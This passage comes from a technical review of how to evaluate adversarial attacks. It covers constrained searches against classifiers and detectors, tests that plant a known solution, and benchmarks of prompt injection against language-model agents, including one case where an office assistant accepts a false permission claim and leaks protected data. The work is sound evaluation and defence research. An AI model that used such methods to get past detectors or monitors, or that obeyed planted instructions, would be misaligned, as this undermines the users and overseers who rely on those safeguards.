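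Later results support that warning. Yun and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on their own detector, at a limit of 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%. Orthogonal descent left a robust accuracy of 33.7%, and the old weighted sum left 20.7% to 23.4%, depending on λ. The two attacks followed different protocols, so this is not a clean comparison of the methods. Still, a team that used only orthogonal descent would have overstated this detector's robustness by at least ten percentage points.

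A result from Lapid and colleagues is harder to interpret. They attacked 18 combinations of detector and dataset with a limit of 16/255, and the two remedies succeeded on average 84% to 99% of the time, depending on the dataset. After they retrained the detectors on images produced by orthogonal descent, the success rate fell to 6% or less in every case. Retraining may have left few solutions, or it may have only made them harder for the search to find, since the detectors had learned to resist the same family of attacks used to test them.

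Another test suggests that the search failed at least some of the time. When Lapid and colleagues varied the perturbation limit, the attacks generally succeeded less often at larger limits. As in the loan-data experiment with TabTransformer, a perfect search against a fixed system could not produce this pattern.

### Handling several constraints since 2025

*Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) still uses the weighted sum to attack a malware classifier and a detector of adversarial inputs at the same time. Other recent work changes the weights during the search, enforces the easy constraints exactly, or edits conflicting gradients.

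*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* takes the first approach, using an augmented Lagrangian. The score contains a weight for each constraint, called a multiplier, and a squared penalty for breaking it. In the usual form of the method, the multiplier rises after each round in which the constraint is still broken and falls towards zero when the constraint is satisfied with a margin. The squared penalties push the search towards the feasible region even if the initial multipliers are poor. This removes the need to guess one λ that works throughout, but the search is local and can still get stuck.

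Some constraints are simple enough to enforce exactly. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, studied attacks under a limit on the total change to an image. That limit alone lets an attacker alter a few pixels drastically, and they added a cap on the change to any single pixel value. After each step, their method moves the image to the nearest one that satisfies both limits and stays within the valid range of pixel values. To do this, it shrinks every change by the same amount, stopping at zero, cuts off whatever exceeds the cap or the valid range, and adjusts the amount of shrinking until the total change is within its limit.

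An attack can miss a solution if it searches without the cap and then trims the finished image to fit. Trimming removes part of the change once the search is over, so the attack cannot make up for the loss elsewhere. Enforcing the cap during the search raised the success rate by up to 88 percentage points over trimming afterwards. An evaluator who only trimmed could have concluded that the cap protected the model, when trimming had made the attack fail.

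The same experiments exposed search failures in the uncapped attacks. Against one ImageNet classifier, the gradient attack APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. Every capped solution is also a solution without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed solutions for at least 3.75% of the images. Shirian and colleagues attribute such reversals to the optimiser's behaviour. The uncapped runs used the attack's original code, which may also have contributed. Either way, adding a constraint can make solutions easier to find even though it can only rule some out.

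An attack can rarely enforce the relations between features in tabular data exactly, let alone the constraint a detector imposes. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses a learned correction instead. It alternates between taking ordinary attack steps and using a diffusion model (a network that refines an input in stages) to move each altered record back towards the valid region.

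Editing the gradients is the approach closest to orthogonal descent. *DRIFT* (2026) attacks models that control robots from camera images, using a patch that must disrupt several steps of the model's computation. Adding the gradients for these steps worked less well as the number of steps grew, because the gradients partly cancelled. Editing them with PCGrad raised the success rate from 92% to 100% for three steps and from 77% to 100% for five, but only from 14.9% to 30.9% for ten. *DRIFT* reports that severe conflicts remain over long sequences.

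*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also adjusts gradients orthogonally, to make one perturbation work against several models. It reports that models with very different gradients cause severe conflicts, while models with nearly identical gradients add little variety. The choice of models therefore matters as well as the treatment of their gradients.

Papers disagree somewhat about how much gradient editing can achieve. *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* (2026) concerns image changes that must interfere with several kinds of image generator. It argues that methods such as PCGrad assume the objectives are fundamentally compatible, and that conflicts between very different generators are probably more fundamental. Projection would then produce a poor compromise instead of a solution. The *DRIFT* results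 fit both views, since editing the gradients removed mild conflicts but only reduced the severe one. An evaluator cannot tell from the remaining failures whether the objectives are incompatible or the method has reached its limit.

*MOS-Attack* (2025) addresses the related problem of choosing a loss function for fooling a classifier. It optimises several losses jointly and searches for combinations that work well together. This could make a search less likely to fail because of one badly chosen loss, but all the losses serve the single constraint of fooling the classifier, so the method alone does not address evading a detector as well.

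### When solutions fill very little of the space

A search may also fail because solutions are rare. Suppose solutions fill a share s of the space and the search draws N independent, uniformly random samples. Each sample misses with probability 1 − s, so all of them miss with probability (1 − s)^N. If solutions fill one millionth of the space, 100,000 samples all miss about 90% of the time. The evaluator would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of at least one hit.

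One millionth is a high estimate for problems with many variables. If the solutions cover half the allowed range of each of 20 variables, they fill only about a millionth of the space. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Even if solutions covered 90% of the allowed range of each value, they would fill less than 10^−140 of the space, and no feasible amount of random sampling would be likely to find one.

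Gradient attacks do better because they only need to start somewhere that leads to a solution, rather than land on one directly. In the first one-variable problem from the introduction, the solutions fill about 18% of the range, but descent reaches them from 52.5% of it. For a gradient attack with independent random starts, s should therefore be the share of starts that lead to a solution. That share can be smaller than the share of the space that solutions fill if the slopes lead away from the solutions. The Honeypot defence is designed to cause this with its decoys.

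*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a proposition titled "Attack failure does not imply robustness". According to the proposition, for a randomised attack that tests N candidates, there are models that violate the required property but that the attack classifies as safe with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The proof uses a model that takes a number between 0 and 1 as input and fails only on a set of size ε. N independent samples all miss that set with probability (1 − ε)^N, which approaches 1 as ε shrinks.

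The proposition is broader than this proof supports. It includes attacks that use earlier results to choose later candidates, but the proof assumes independent samples. The formula also relies on uniform sampling, since a sampler that happened to favour the failing set would find it more often.

A different argument covers adaptive attacks, as long as they learn about the model only by testing candidates. Suppose such an attack tests 100,000 candidates on a model that never fails, and the range is divided into ten million equal pieces. The attack visits each piece 0.01 times on average, so it enters at least one piece with a probability of 1% or less. A second model that fails only inside that piece returns the same results as the first until the attack enters the piece. Until then, the attack chooses candidates in the same way, so it finds no failure at least 99% of the time. This argument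 does not apply to an attacker who can read the model's code or parameters, because they might find the flaw directly.

The proposition shows what can happen in the worst case. Its model is built around a hidden flaw, and the proof does not establish how often trained networks contain flaws that small. An evaluator may have good reason to think such flaws are rare in a particular system, but a count of failed attempts is not such a reason. Gokavarapu and colleagues state that the evaluator also needs either a known minimum size for the failing set or a search that provably covers the whole space. A test with a planted solution can show that a search finds one particular target, but it does not establish a minimum size for the others.

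## Reading the record of a failed search

Each failed attempt leaves a record of what the attack sent, how each violation changed and why the run ended. The record often shows that the search went wrong, and sometimes shows how to fix it.

### Did the attempts reach the system?

Before looking at optimisation curves, the evaluator should check that each attack reached the agent and that its outcome has a valid score. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for services that automatically attack language-model agents (programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks). It records timeouts and failed deliveries separately from completed runs, because neither shows that the agent resisted. Suppose 10 of 100 attacks succeed, 60 fail and 30 time out. Counting the timeouts as failures gives a success rate of 10%, but if every run had finished, the rate could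 have been between 10% and 40%.

Undelivered attacks can make up most of a test without anyone noticing. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports an audit of a prompt-injection benchmark in which 39 of 43 attack texts never reached the agent. The test program ran each scenario anyway, on default content, and counted it as an attack. It also made scoring errors in the opposite direction, by recording a success whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's task required that tool. An agent that ignored the attack and did its job could therefore count as compromised. A simple safeguard is to send one attack known to work and one harmless task through the undefended system, and check that the scorer labels both correctly.

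Sometimes the agent never reaches a planted attack. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), which tests agents that operate phone apps, excludes a run from the attack success rate if the agent was not capable enough to reach the planted text, because a less capable agent would otherwise look safe. However, a defence can also steer the agent away from the planted text, and excluding those runs would hide part of its effect. *MetaPI* (2026) therefore reports both a net rate over all attacks and an effective rate that excludes attacks the agent is confirmed not to have reached. If the agent never reaches 40 of 100 attacks and 6 of the other 60 succeed, the net rate is 6% and the effective rate is 10%. Attacks that the defence blocks after the agent reaches them count towards the total in both rates.

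An attack can also fail because the defended system no longer works. *RvB* (2026) sets an attacking AI team against one that patches the software, and separately counts attacks that fail only because the patch broke the service.

One of Zhou and colleagues' two trials gives an example of a valid null result. The attack service Promptfoo sent a coding agent ten messages to try to make it reveal a secret key. The agent answered all ten, and neither a search of its replies for the known secrets nor a check of the execution trace found a leak. In the other trial, an office assistant refused at first, accepted a false claim of permission in the fourth message, and leaked the protected information in the fifth, the last the test allowed. A limit of four messages would have produced a null result, even though the transcript would have shown the assistant accepting the false claim.

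### One curve for each constraint

For a gradient attack, the equivalent of the transcript is a record of how much the attack violates each constraint at every step. The evaluator should plot each constraint separately, because a combined score can fall steadily while the violation of one constraint grows.

| Pattern | What it suggests | What to try | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still falling when the run ends | The search stopped too early | Continue from the last point | Whether the curve would level off above zero |
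| One violation rises whenever the other falls | The steps are too long, or the constraints conflict nearby | Shorter steps, or another way of combining gradients | Whether some other input meets both constraints |
| One constraint met with room to spare, the other stuck | The score rewards unnecessary slack, or the search has reached a locally infeasible point | Count only positive violations, and use new starting points | Whether the stuck constraint can be met elsewhere |
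| Flat from the start | The gradient is zero or missing, or the attack is not reaching the system | Check the gradient and the delivery | Almost everything, since the search barely moved |

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) show the third pattern in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*. Their solver tries to raise the classifier's loss and bring the image within the perturbation limit, and they plot progress on each separately. On one image, the solver kept raising the loss long after the classifier was wrong, but was slow to bring the image within the limit. This is a form of perturbation waste. They then capped the loss just above the point of misclassification, so that raising it further no longer improved the objective. With the cap, the solver found a misclassified image within the limit in a few steps.

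The reason a run ended also matters. Most attacks stop after a fixed number of steps. Liang and colleagues' solver also reports the remaining constraint violation and an estimate of stationarity, which measures how close the search is to a point where small steps bring no improvement. It stops early only if both are within a tolerance, so a run that reaches the step limit has failed to meet at least one tolerance. If the violation is still too large, the run has not produced an image within the perturbation limit. If both are within tolerance but the classifier still labels the image correctly, the search has probably reached a local optimum, and a new start or a new loss is more promising than extra steps.

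Liang and colleagues also raised the step limit on two attacks from AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks. On 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from a subset of ImageNet, the default limit often stopped the search before it reached its best value. The number of steps needed varied from image to image, and even limits of 500 and 1,000 steps were sometimes too low.

A careful stopping rule does not make up for a poor loss. In one CIFAR-10 test, on a classifier that was right on 90.8% of unaltered images, Liang and colleagues' solver left a robust accuracy of 88.7% with one common loss and 68.2% with another. AutoAttack's main gradient attack lowered it to 67.3% with the two losses combined, and it can be about ten times faster than the solver on this kind of problem. The solver's advantage is a clearer record of why it stopped.

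### Six failures and how to detect them

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns this kind of inspection into automatic tests. It lists six ways a gradient attack can go wrong, with an indicator and a remedy for each.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Indicator | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shattered gradients | Part of the model has no usable derivative or causes numerical errors | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | Replace that part's derivative with a simple stand-in |
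| 2. Stochastic gradients | Randomness or a very uneven loss makes the gradient uninformative | The loss changes by at least 10% on average across 100 almost identical inputs | Average the loss over many random variations |
| 3. Implementation errors | The attack returns its last point and discards an earlier success | An earlier point was adversarial but the last one is not | Return the best point |
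| 4. Non-converging attack | The attack uses too few steps or a poor step size | The last ten steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| 5. Non-adaptive attack | The attack targets a substitute that lacks part of the defence | The result fools the substitute but not the real system | Include every part of the defence in the loss |
| 6. Unreachable misclassification | The search gets stuck in a flat region or a bad local minimum | The attack fails even without a perturbation limit | Change the loss |

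The fourth indicator uses the best loss found so far, which never rises. If this loss drops from 5.0 to 1.0 over the whole run and from 1.2 to 1.0 in the last ten steps, those steps account for 5% of the total improvement (0.2 of 4.0), so the indicator flags the run. The best-so-far curve doesn't show oscillation, so the evaluator should keep the raw curves too.

The third failure is an ordinary programming error. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD attack of all four most-used Python libraries for generating adversarial examples.

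They recommend checking the first two indicators on a small sample before the main run, since either failure would make the run useless. After the run, the evaluator checks indicators three to five, fixes whatever they flag, and repeats the attack on the affected inputs. If nothing is flagged and the attack still fails, the evaluator checks the sixth indicator.

To try this out, Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated seven published defences on 100 test images each. Two of the seven, Turning a Weakness into a Strength and Deep Neural Rejection, reject suspicious inputs.

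| Defence | Failures flagged in the original attack | Robust accuracy before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 1, 6 | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations | 2, 3, 4 | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 4, 6 | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 4, 6 | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 5 | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 4, 6 | 75% | 3% |

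The repairs were often small. Defensive distillation trains a classifier to give such extreme probabilities that the gradient vanishes numerically. Attacking the scores from which the classifier computes those probabilities was enough to lower robust accuracy from 95% to 1%. For ensemble diversity, the repair was to run 100 steps instead of 10. (The paper's text gives 0.01% for JPEG compression after repair, but 100 images cannot produce that figure, and its results table has 1%.)

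These results show that the indicators can explain known failures. Pintor and colleagues chose the defences because earlier work had shown that most of the original evaluations were wrong, so the experiment does not measure how often the indicators would miss an unfamiliar failure. The indicators raised no flags on two evaluations that Pintor and colleagues considered sound, one of an undefended network and one of a network trained on adversarial examples. They also warn that a run with no flags is not evidence that a stronger attack would fail. The repaired attack on k-Winners-Take-All still raised two flags, so even the 9% may be too high.

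### Why an attack without a perturbation limit should succeed

The sixth test works because a successful attack is known to exist. Without a perturbation limit, an attacker who wants a photograph of a dog classified as something else can replace it with a photograph of a cat. As long as the classifier recognises some cats, the feasible region is not empty, and a null result must be a search failure. The same reasoning covers most detectors. A detector that rejects 5% of harmless images accepts the other 95%, which will normally include correctly classified images of other classes.

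If an attack cannot find any of the solutions that exist under a loose limit, there is little reason to trust its null result under a strict limit, where solutions are rarer. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because an attack may solve an easy problem and still fail on a hard one.

The test needs more care when other constraints remain. For example, altered malware must still do its damage, and removing the limit on changed bytes does not guarantee that a working file can evade the detector. The evaluator then needs a known example of a working file that evades it.

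Pintor and colleagues also tested six models that were considered robust, most of them from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. For every model, gradient attacks with no limit on perturbation size failed on at least two of the ten images tried. For one model, with a reported robust accuracy of 90%, they failed on all ten. Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. Such a failure shows that the attack has a defect, but not how far the reported accuracy would fall if someone repaired the attack.

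### Loosening one constraint at a time

Removing the perturbation limit is an extreme case of a more general method, in which the evaluator loosens or drops one constraint at a time, repeats the search, and plots the smallest total violation found against the threshold.

The two one-variable problems from the introduction show how to read the plot. The descent again starts at x = 1.4 and ends in the right valley, but the evaluator now accepts any violation up to a threshold t.

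| Threshold t | First problem: smallest remaining violation | Does a solution exist? | Second problem: smallest remaining violation | Does a solution exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | Yes | 0.69 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | Yes | 0.59 | Yes |
| 0.3 | Search succeeds | Yes | 0.39 | Yes |
| 0.7 | Search succeeds | Yes | Search succeeds | Yes |

In the first problem, the search starts to succeed at a threshold of about 0.29, but x = −1 solves even the strict problem. The failures at lower thresholds therefore don't show that the strict problem has no solution. In the second, the strict problem does have no solution. A threshold of 0.1 is enough for one to exist, but the search needs almost 0.7. The threshold at which a search first succeeds is only an upper bound on how much loosening is necessary.

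When an attack must meet several constraints, loosening them shows where the conflict lies for that search. If the attack succeeds without the detector and fails with it, the difficulty is in passing the detector while meeting the other constraints. The same attack may also succeed if the evaluator keeps the detector and removes the perturbation limit, so dropping constraints does not identify a single one as the cause. In Dai and Zhang's example, a sum must be at most 1 and also at least 2, and dropping either requirement removes the conflict. Measuring how far the bounds must move is more informative. In this example, moving either bound by 1 is enough, as is moving both by a half.

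For a detector, the natural scale is the false-positive rate. Bryniarski and colleagues' tests at 5% and 50% give two points on a curve of attack success against that rate. Tests at intermediate rates would show whether success declines gradually or collapses at one threshold. A collapse could mean that solutions stop existing there, or that they still exist but the search no longer finds them.

A solution to the looser problem can also serve as a starting point for the strict one. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea in an attack that runs in cycles of 30 steps. For the first ten steps of each cycle, the image may exceed the perturbation limit. It may exceed it by up to half the limit in the first cycle, and this allowance halves with each later cycle. The rest of the cycle uses the strict limit. After every step,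 the attack tests a copy of the image trimmed to the strict limit, so every witness it reports meets the original constraint.

Pan and colleagues compared the attack with AutoAttack on 105 robust models. It found more adversarial examples on 95 of them and needed about one thirty-eighth as many evaluations of the model. On one CIFAR-10 model, it succeeded on 18 images that AutoAttack had missed. Pan and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on these images with 100 different random seeds. On eight of them it succeeded in 5% to 47% of runs. On the other ten it failed every time, which could have been mistaken for strong evidence of robustness even though adversarial examples existed.

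Pan and colleagues reran their attack without loosening on six models. Robust accuracy rose by only 0.12 to 0.27 percentage points, but the attack no longer did better than AutoAttack on any of them, so loosening accounts for its whole advantage in success rate on these models. Most of the speed must come from other parts of the design. When they added loosening to AutoAttack, robust accuracy fell by at most 0.05 points on the two models they tried, so the benefit depends on the rest of the attack.

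These small differences also make Pintor and colleagues' warning about robust models less alarming. Pan and colleagues print results for 50 RobustBench models, and the largest drop below AutoAttack's figure was 0.71 points. AutoAttack missed solutions, but its estimates for these models did not fall drastically, as the estimates for the seven older defences had. Pan and colleagues' attack also follows gradients, so it may miss some of the same solutions as AutoAttack.

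### A search with more freedom should not find less

If every solution to a narrow problem also solves a wider one, a perfect search cannot do worse on the wider problem. Simonetto and colleagues' attack on TabTransformer and Lapid and colleagues' attacks on detectors both did worse at larger perturbation limits. Checking for this requires only results that the evaluator often already has.

The record of a failed search is best read goal by goal. Suppose a narrow attack succeeds on goals 1 to 10 and a wider one on goals 5 to 20. The wider attack has the higher total, 16 against 10, but it missed goals 1 to 4, even though the narrow attack's solutions were also available to it. The evaluator should count these goals as successes for the wider attack and find out why its search missed them.

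Attacks with gradients should likewise do at least as well as attacks without them, because an attacker who can read a model's gradients can also ignore them. According to Pintor and colleagues, RobustBench flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if AutoAttack's gradient-free attack finds a lower robust accuracy than its gradient attacks. They note that this check will miss some flawed evaluations, because searching without gradients is harder and the gradient-free attack may fail as well.

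Before applying the check, the evaluator has to establish that the wider attack could have reproduced the narrower one. A result in *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) depends on this. The defended system ranks its inputs by trust, with the operator's instructions at the top, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. Before the model answers, a cleaning stage is meant to strip commands from everything below the operator's level. The attacks were designed to make the final answer follow a planted instruction anyway, such as one to turn a summary into a haiku.

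Attackers with inside knowledge of the defence and attackers who saw only its outputs each got through in about 4 of 30 scenarios. Another attack, which coordinated instructions across several untrusted inputs, got through in none of 30. Shkolnikov concludes that the coordinated attack did no better than attacks on a single input. The results support that conclusion for this search, but they don't show that coordination gives an attacker no advantage.

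If the coordinated attack was free to leave all but one input untouched, it could have copied any successful single-input attack. At least four of its failures were then search failures, provided that both attacks were tested on the same 30 scenarios. If it had to plant something in every input, the two attacks had different constraints. The extra instructions might have made the attack easier for the cleaning stage to detect, so even a perfect search might have found nothing. The paper does not say which of these applies, or whether the coordinated search could start from the single-input successes. It does say that the coordinated attack reused the search that had tuned the defence's own prompts, so its different result may partly reflect a different optimiser.

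The evaluator could settle much of this by replaying the texts that succeeded on a single input. Each text would be run through the coordinated attack's test program with the other inputs unaltered, and run several times because a language model's answers can vary. If the texts still worked and the coordinated attack's rules allowed them, its search had missed known solutions. If they stopped working, the evaluator would next compare how the two tests delivered and scored their attacks.

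## Testing the search on problems with a planted solution

Replaying a known witness is a good check on a search, but an evaluator who has only null results has no witness to replay. Zimmermann and colleagues plant one by altering the defended model so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example within the perturbation limit. They then run the original attack on the altered model. If the attack misses solutions known to exist, its failure against the real defence is poor evidence that the defence works.

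They call this the binarization test because the altered model has only two classes. The test depends only on whether the attack succeeds, so it works whether or not the attack uses gradients. Pintor and colleagues instead use indicators to look for faults in the record of a run.

### Building the altered model

A standard image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. The readout, which is the last layer, turns the features into a score for each class. The test keeps the extractor and replaces the readout. For each test image, the evaluator takes these steps:

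1. Draw 999 random points within the perturbation limit, stopping just short of its edge, and add the original image. These are the inner points.
2. Draw one point on the edge of the permitted region. This is the planted solution.
3. Pass all the points through the extractor, and train a new readout to put the inner points in one class and the planted solution in the other.
4. Check that the readout gets every point right. If it does, the planted solution is a witness, since it lies within the limit and has a different class from the original image. If it does not, skip the image.
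5. Run the original attack, unchanged, on the new model, and record whether it finds any permitted input in the other class.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds a witness, whether or not it is the planted one. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 images from CIFAR-10 and set the pass mark at 0.95.

Keeping the extractor preserves most of what might make an attack fail, such as a processing step with no useful gradient. Very large or very small class scores can also make a weak attack fail, so Zimmermann and colleagues rescale the new readout's scores to match the range of the original ones.

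The new readout is easy to attack on its own. If the extractor simply passed on the pixel values, the readout's score would be a weighted sum of them, and an attack could maximise it in one step by moving every value by the full limit in the direction that raises the score. The attack would therefore succeed whenever a planted solution existed. When a gradient attack fails the test, the likely cause is something in the extractor or a fault in the attack.

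Some defences need a different version of the test. One defence combines several readouts, so Zimmermann and colleagues trained several two-class readouts for it. Another assigns each image to the nearest of a set of fixed reference points, and they reused two of those points as the new classes. They warn that some designs, such as classifiers built from generative models, may not allow an equivalent change.

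### Two tests for defences with a detector

If the defence includes a detector, the planted solution must fool the classifier and pass the detector. In the regular test, the evaluator redraws the edge point until the detector accepts it, then trains the readout as before. The detector itself does not change. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix keeps points that the detector flags, which contradicts the main text. An evaluator should follow the main text.)

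Some attacks also need an example of the other class to imitate. The evaluator supplies such examples by drawing points that the detector accepts but that lie outside the perturbation limit, and training the readout to put them in the same class as the planted solution.

An attack that ignores the detector could pass the regular test, because the developers tuned the detector for the original classification task and it may flag very little in the new one. The inverted test fixes this by reversing the detector's decision. The planted solution must then be an input that the detector flags, and the attack has to find a flagged input in the other class.

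Suppose an attack always fools the classifier but ignores the detector, which flags 3% of the attack's outputs. The attack scores 0.97 on the regular test and 0.03 on the inverted one. If the detector flagged 97% of the outputs, the scores would swap. Such an attack's two scores add up to about 1, so it cannot reach 0.95 on both. The sum is approximate because each test plants a different solution and trains a different readout. Zimmermann and colleagues require an attack to pass both tests, and they report the lower score.

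### Results for thirteen published defences

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of thirteen peer-reviewed defences, three of which had detectors. Other researchers had already broken eleven of the defences. For each of those eleven, Zimmermann and colleagues also tested a stronger attack that had substantially reduced the defence's robust accuracy.

| | Stronger attack passed | Stronger attack failed | Total |
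|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack failed | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Original attack passed | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The two defences that nobody had yet broken give the clearest demonstration, because the test result came before the repair. One was a training method that Sarkar and colleagues published in 2021. The attack in its original evaluation found a solution for only 4% of the images (a score of 0.04), although every image had one. Zimmermann and colleagues then found that an error in the evaluation code let the network's normalisation statistics keep changing during the attack, which altered the model. The researchers froze these statistics and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The attack then scored 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

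The other was ML-LOO, a detector from 2020. Its original attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. The sum, 0.89, is roughly what an attack would score if it usually fooled the classifier but did not account for the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues confirmed that the attack targeted only the classifier. They wrote a new attack that fools the classifier while making the image's features resemble those of a harmless image. The new attack scored 0.99 and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

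The test has since revealed a weakness in the evaluation of a defence that had passed a looser check. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) examined a classifier that combines predictions from several layers and several noisy copies of each image. An attack without a perturbation limit could turn a blank image into one with recognisable features of the target class, which suggested that the gradients were usable. However, the original evaluation passed the planted test on only 60% of images. An adaptive attack then cut robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

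### Setting the difficulty

A planted problem can be so easy that any attack solves it. To check for this, Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random search on each altered model. It tries 400 points, half from inside the permitted region and half from its corners, where every pixel value has changed by the full limit. The random attack success rate is the share of images on which at least one point succeeds.

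Random search can succeed often even when the target is small. If solutions filled the same share s of the sampled space for every image, the random search would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − s)^400. A success rate of 75% then corresponds to an s of about 0.35%, or one point in 290. The evaluator would have to shrink the target to about one point in 7,800 to lower the rate to 5%.

The evaluator can make the test easier by planting more solutions, or harder by adding inner points, which train the readout to assign more of the region to the original class. Moving the boundary between the two classes closer to the planted solution also makes the test harder. Suppose the highest-scoring inner point scores 0.2 and the planted solution scores 1.0. A boundary halfway between them lies at 0.6, but one placed 99.9% of the way towards the planted solution lies at 0.9992, and far fewer inputs score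 above it.

Zimmermann and colleagues set this last parameter, which they call κ, to 0.999. They define κ as the relative distance between the boundary and the planted solution, which contradicts their remark that a larger κ brings the two closer together. Taken literally, the definition would put the boundary in the example at 0.2008, next to the inner points, and make the test much easier. The remark fits their results, so it is the one to implement.

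Their results for one defence show that a harder version of the test can reveal a difference between attacks that an easy version would have hidden. Three attacks left the defence with robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the boundary moved towards the planted solution, the test scores of the two weaker attacks fell, while the strongest kept a perfect score.

They recommend starting with the hardest settings and easing them until the attack's score is almost perfect. If no setting achieves this, the attack fails the test. If one does, the attack must also score well above the random search. Otherwise, an evaluator could ease the test until a bad attack passed. They don't specify how large the difference must be, so an evaluation should report both scores at every setting tried.

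It also helps to compute a separate score for the images that random search could not solve. Suppose random search succeeds on 384 of 512 images, and the attack succeeds on those and 108 more. The attack's overall score is 0.96, which is a pass, but its score on the 128 images that random search failed on is only 0.84.

### Why two flawed evaluations passed

One of the two mistaken passes happened because the test was too easy. For Feature Scattering, a training method from 2019, the random success rate stayed above 75% even with 9,999 inner points. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that many more inner points would have made the test hard enough to expose the attack, but they did not confirm this.

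The other mistaken pass involved EMPIR, which combines several networks of different numerical precision. Its original attack scored perfectly on the planted test. The attack itself worked, but the evaluators had set it to move each image away from the class the model predicted instead of the correct class. If the model had already mislabeled an image, the attack could correct the mistake and raise the measured accuracy. The planted test could not reveal this error because the altered model labels every original image correctly, so the predicted and correct classes always match.

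A planted test can also fail to reveal that an attack breaks the rules. Zhang and colleagues' first attack on the ensemble defence ran in stages and measured the perturbation limit from the output of the previous stage, so it could drift well beyond the real limit. Such an attack might do very well on planted problems. Their corrected version saves each finished image, and a separate program checks it against the original image and the original defence. The same check would be sensible in a planted test.

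### Is a planted solution a fair substitute?

The main objection, which Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, is that a planted solution may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. The evaluator chooses a random point and trains a readout around it, whereas natural adversarial examples depend on the readout the developers trained. The two kinds of solution may also differ in how common they are.

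The four stronger attacks that failed the test show that attacks can fail it for different reasons. One had room for improvement, since it left a robust accuracy of 8.16% when another attack could reach 0.71%. That explanation is less convincing for the Honeypot defence, where Bryniarski and colleagues' attack had already succeeded on every image at the same perturbation limit and false-positive rate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that an even stronger attack may exist, but none could have a higher success rate at those settings. The planted problem was probably harder than the natural one. A stronger attack could still matter at a false-positive rate of 50%, where Bryniarski and colleagues' best result was 93%.

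Zimmermann and colleagues reply that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for trusting an evaluation. They compare a failed test to an error in a mathematical proof, which removes the reason to believe the theorem without showing that it is false. This is a good answer to the worry that planted solutions may be too easy to find, since a pass was never meant to prove robustness. It is a weaker answer to the worry that planted solutions may be too hard to find, because a sufficiently hard test will fail a search that would have found every natural solution. Passing is therefore necessary only if the test has a reasonable difficulty. The condition also applies only to evaluations in which the attack found nothing.

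On their project page, Zimmermann and colleagues make the stronger claim that passing the test gives "compelling evidence" of an attack's power. The EMPIR result is a counterexample, at least for an evaluation as a whole. The test flagged 11 of 13 flawed evaluations (85%), but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 98%. Most of the defences were already known to be broken, and the sample contained no sound original evaluations, so it can't be used to estimate how often the test flags a sound one. These limits matter when turning a test score into a probability that the real system has no solution.

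Attacks can also be compared with one another, without planting a solution. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) ranks implementations of gradient attacks by how close they come to optimal performance under the same conditions. This ranking helps an evaluator choose an attack, but it cannot show that the best one finds the solutions that exist. Planting a solution lets the evaluator check this against a known answer, though only on an artificial problem.

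### What a test for language-model safeguards would need

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no equivalent test for attacks on language-model safeguards. The binarization test does not apply directly, because an attack on a safeguard usually searches for text that produces a harmful answer rather than a change of class. The test's structure still suggests what an equivalent would contain.

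| Part of the test | Image classifier | Language-model safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | Feature extractor, detector and perturbation limit | Filters, monitor, limits on the text and conversation, judge and search budget |
| What changes | The readout | The model, through one deliberate weakness |
| Known witness | An edge point in the other class | A text that meets every constraint in repeated runs |
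| Check that the attack takes the detector into account | Regular and inverted tests | One version in which the witness must pass the monitor, and one in which the monitor must flag it |
| Baseline | Random points within the limit | Random or very simple texts of the same length |

The witness needs repeated runs, because if it works only 30% of the time, a search that finds it and tries it once will seem to have failed 70% of the time.

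The reference system could be a version of the model without safety training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses such a version to score attacks. An attack counts as successful only if it gets past the monitor and the answer is at least as harmful as the unprotected model's answer to the original request. This is the right kind of joint constraint, but the paper uses the unprotected model to judge harm, not as a target for testing the search. Using it as the target would make the test too easy in one respect, because the model would comply with almost anything and the attack would only have to get past the monitor.

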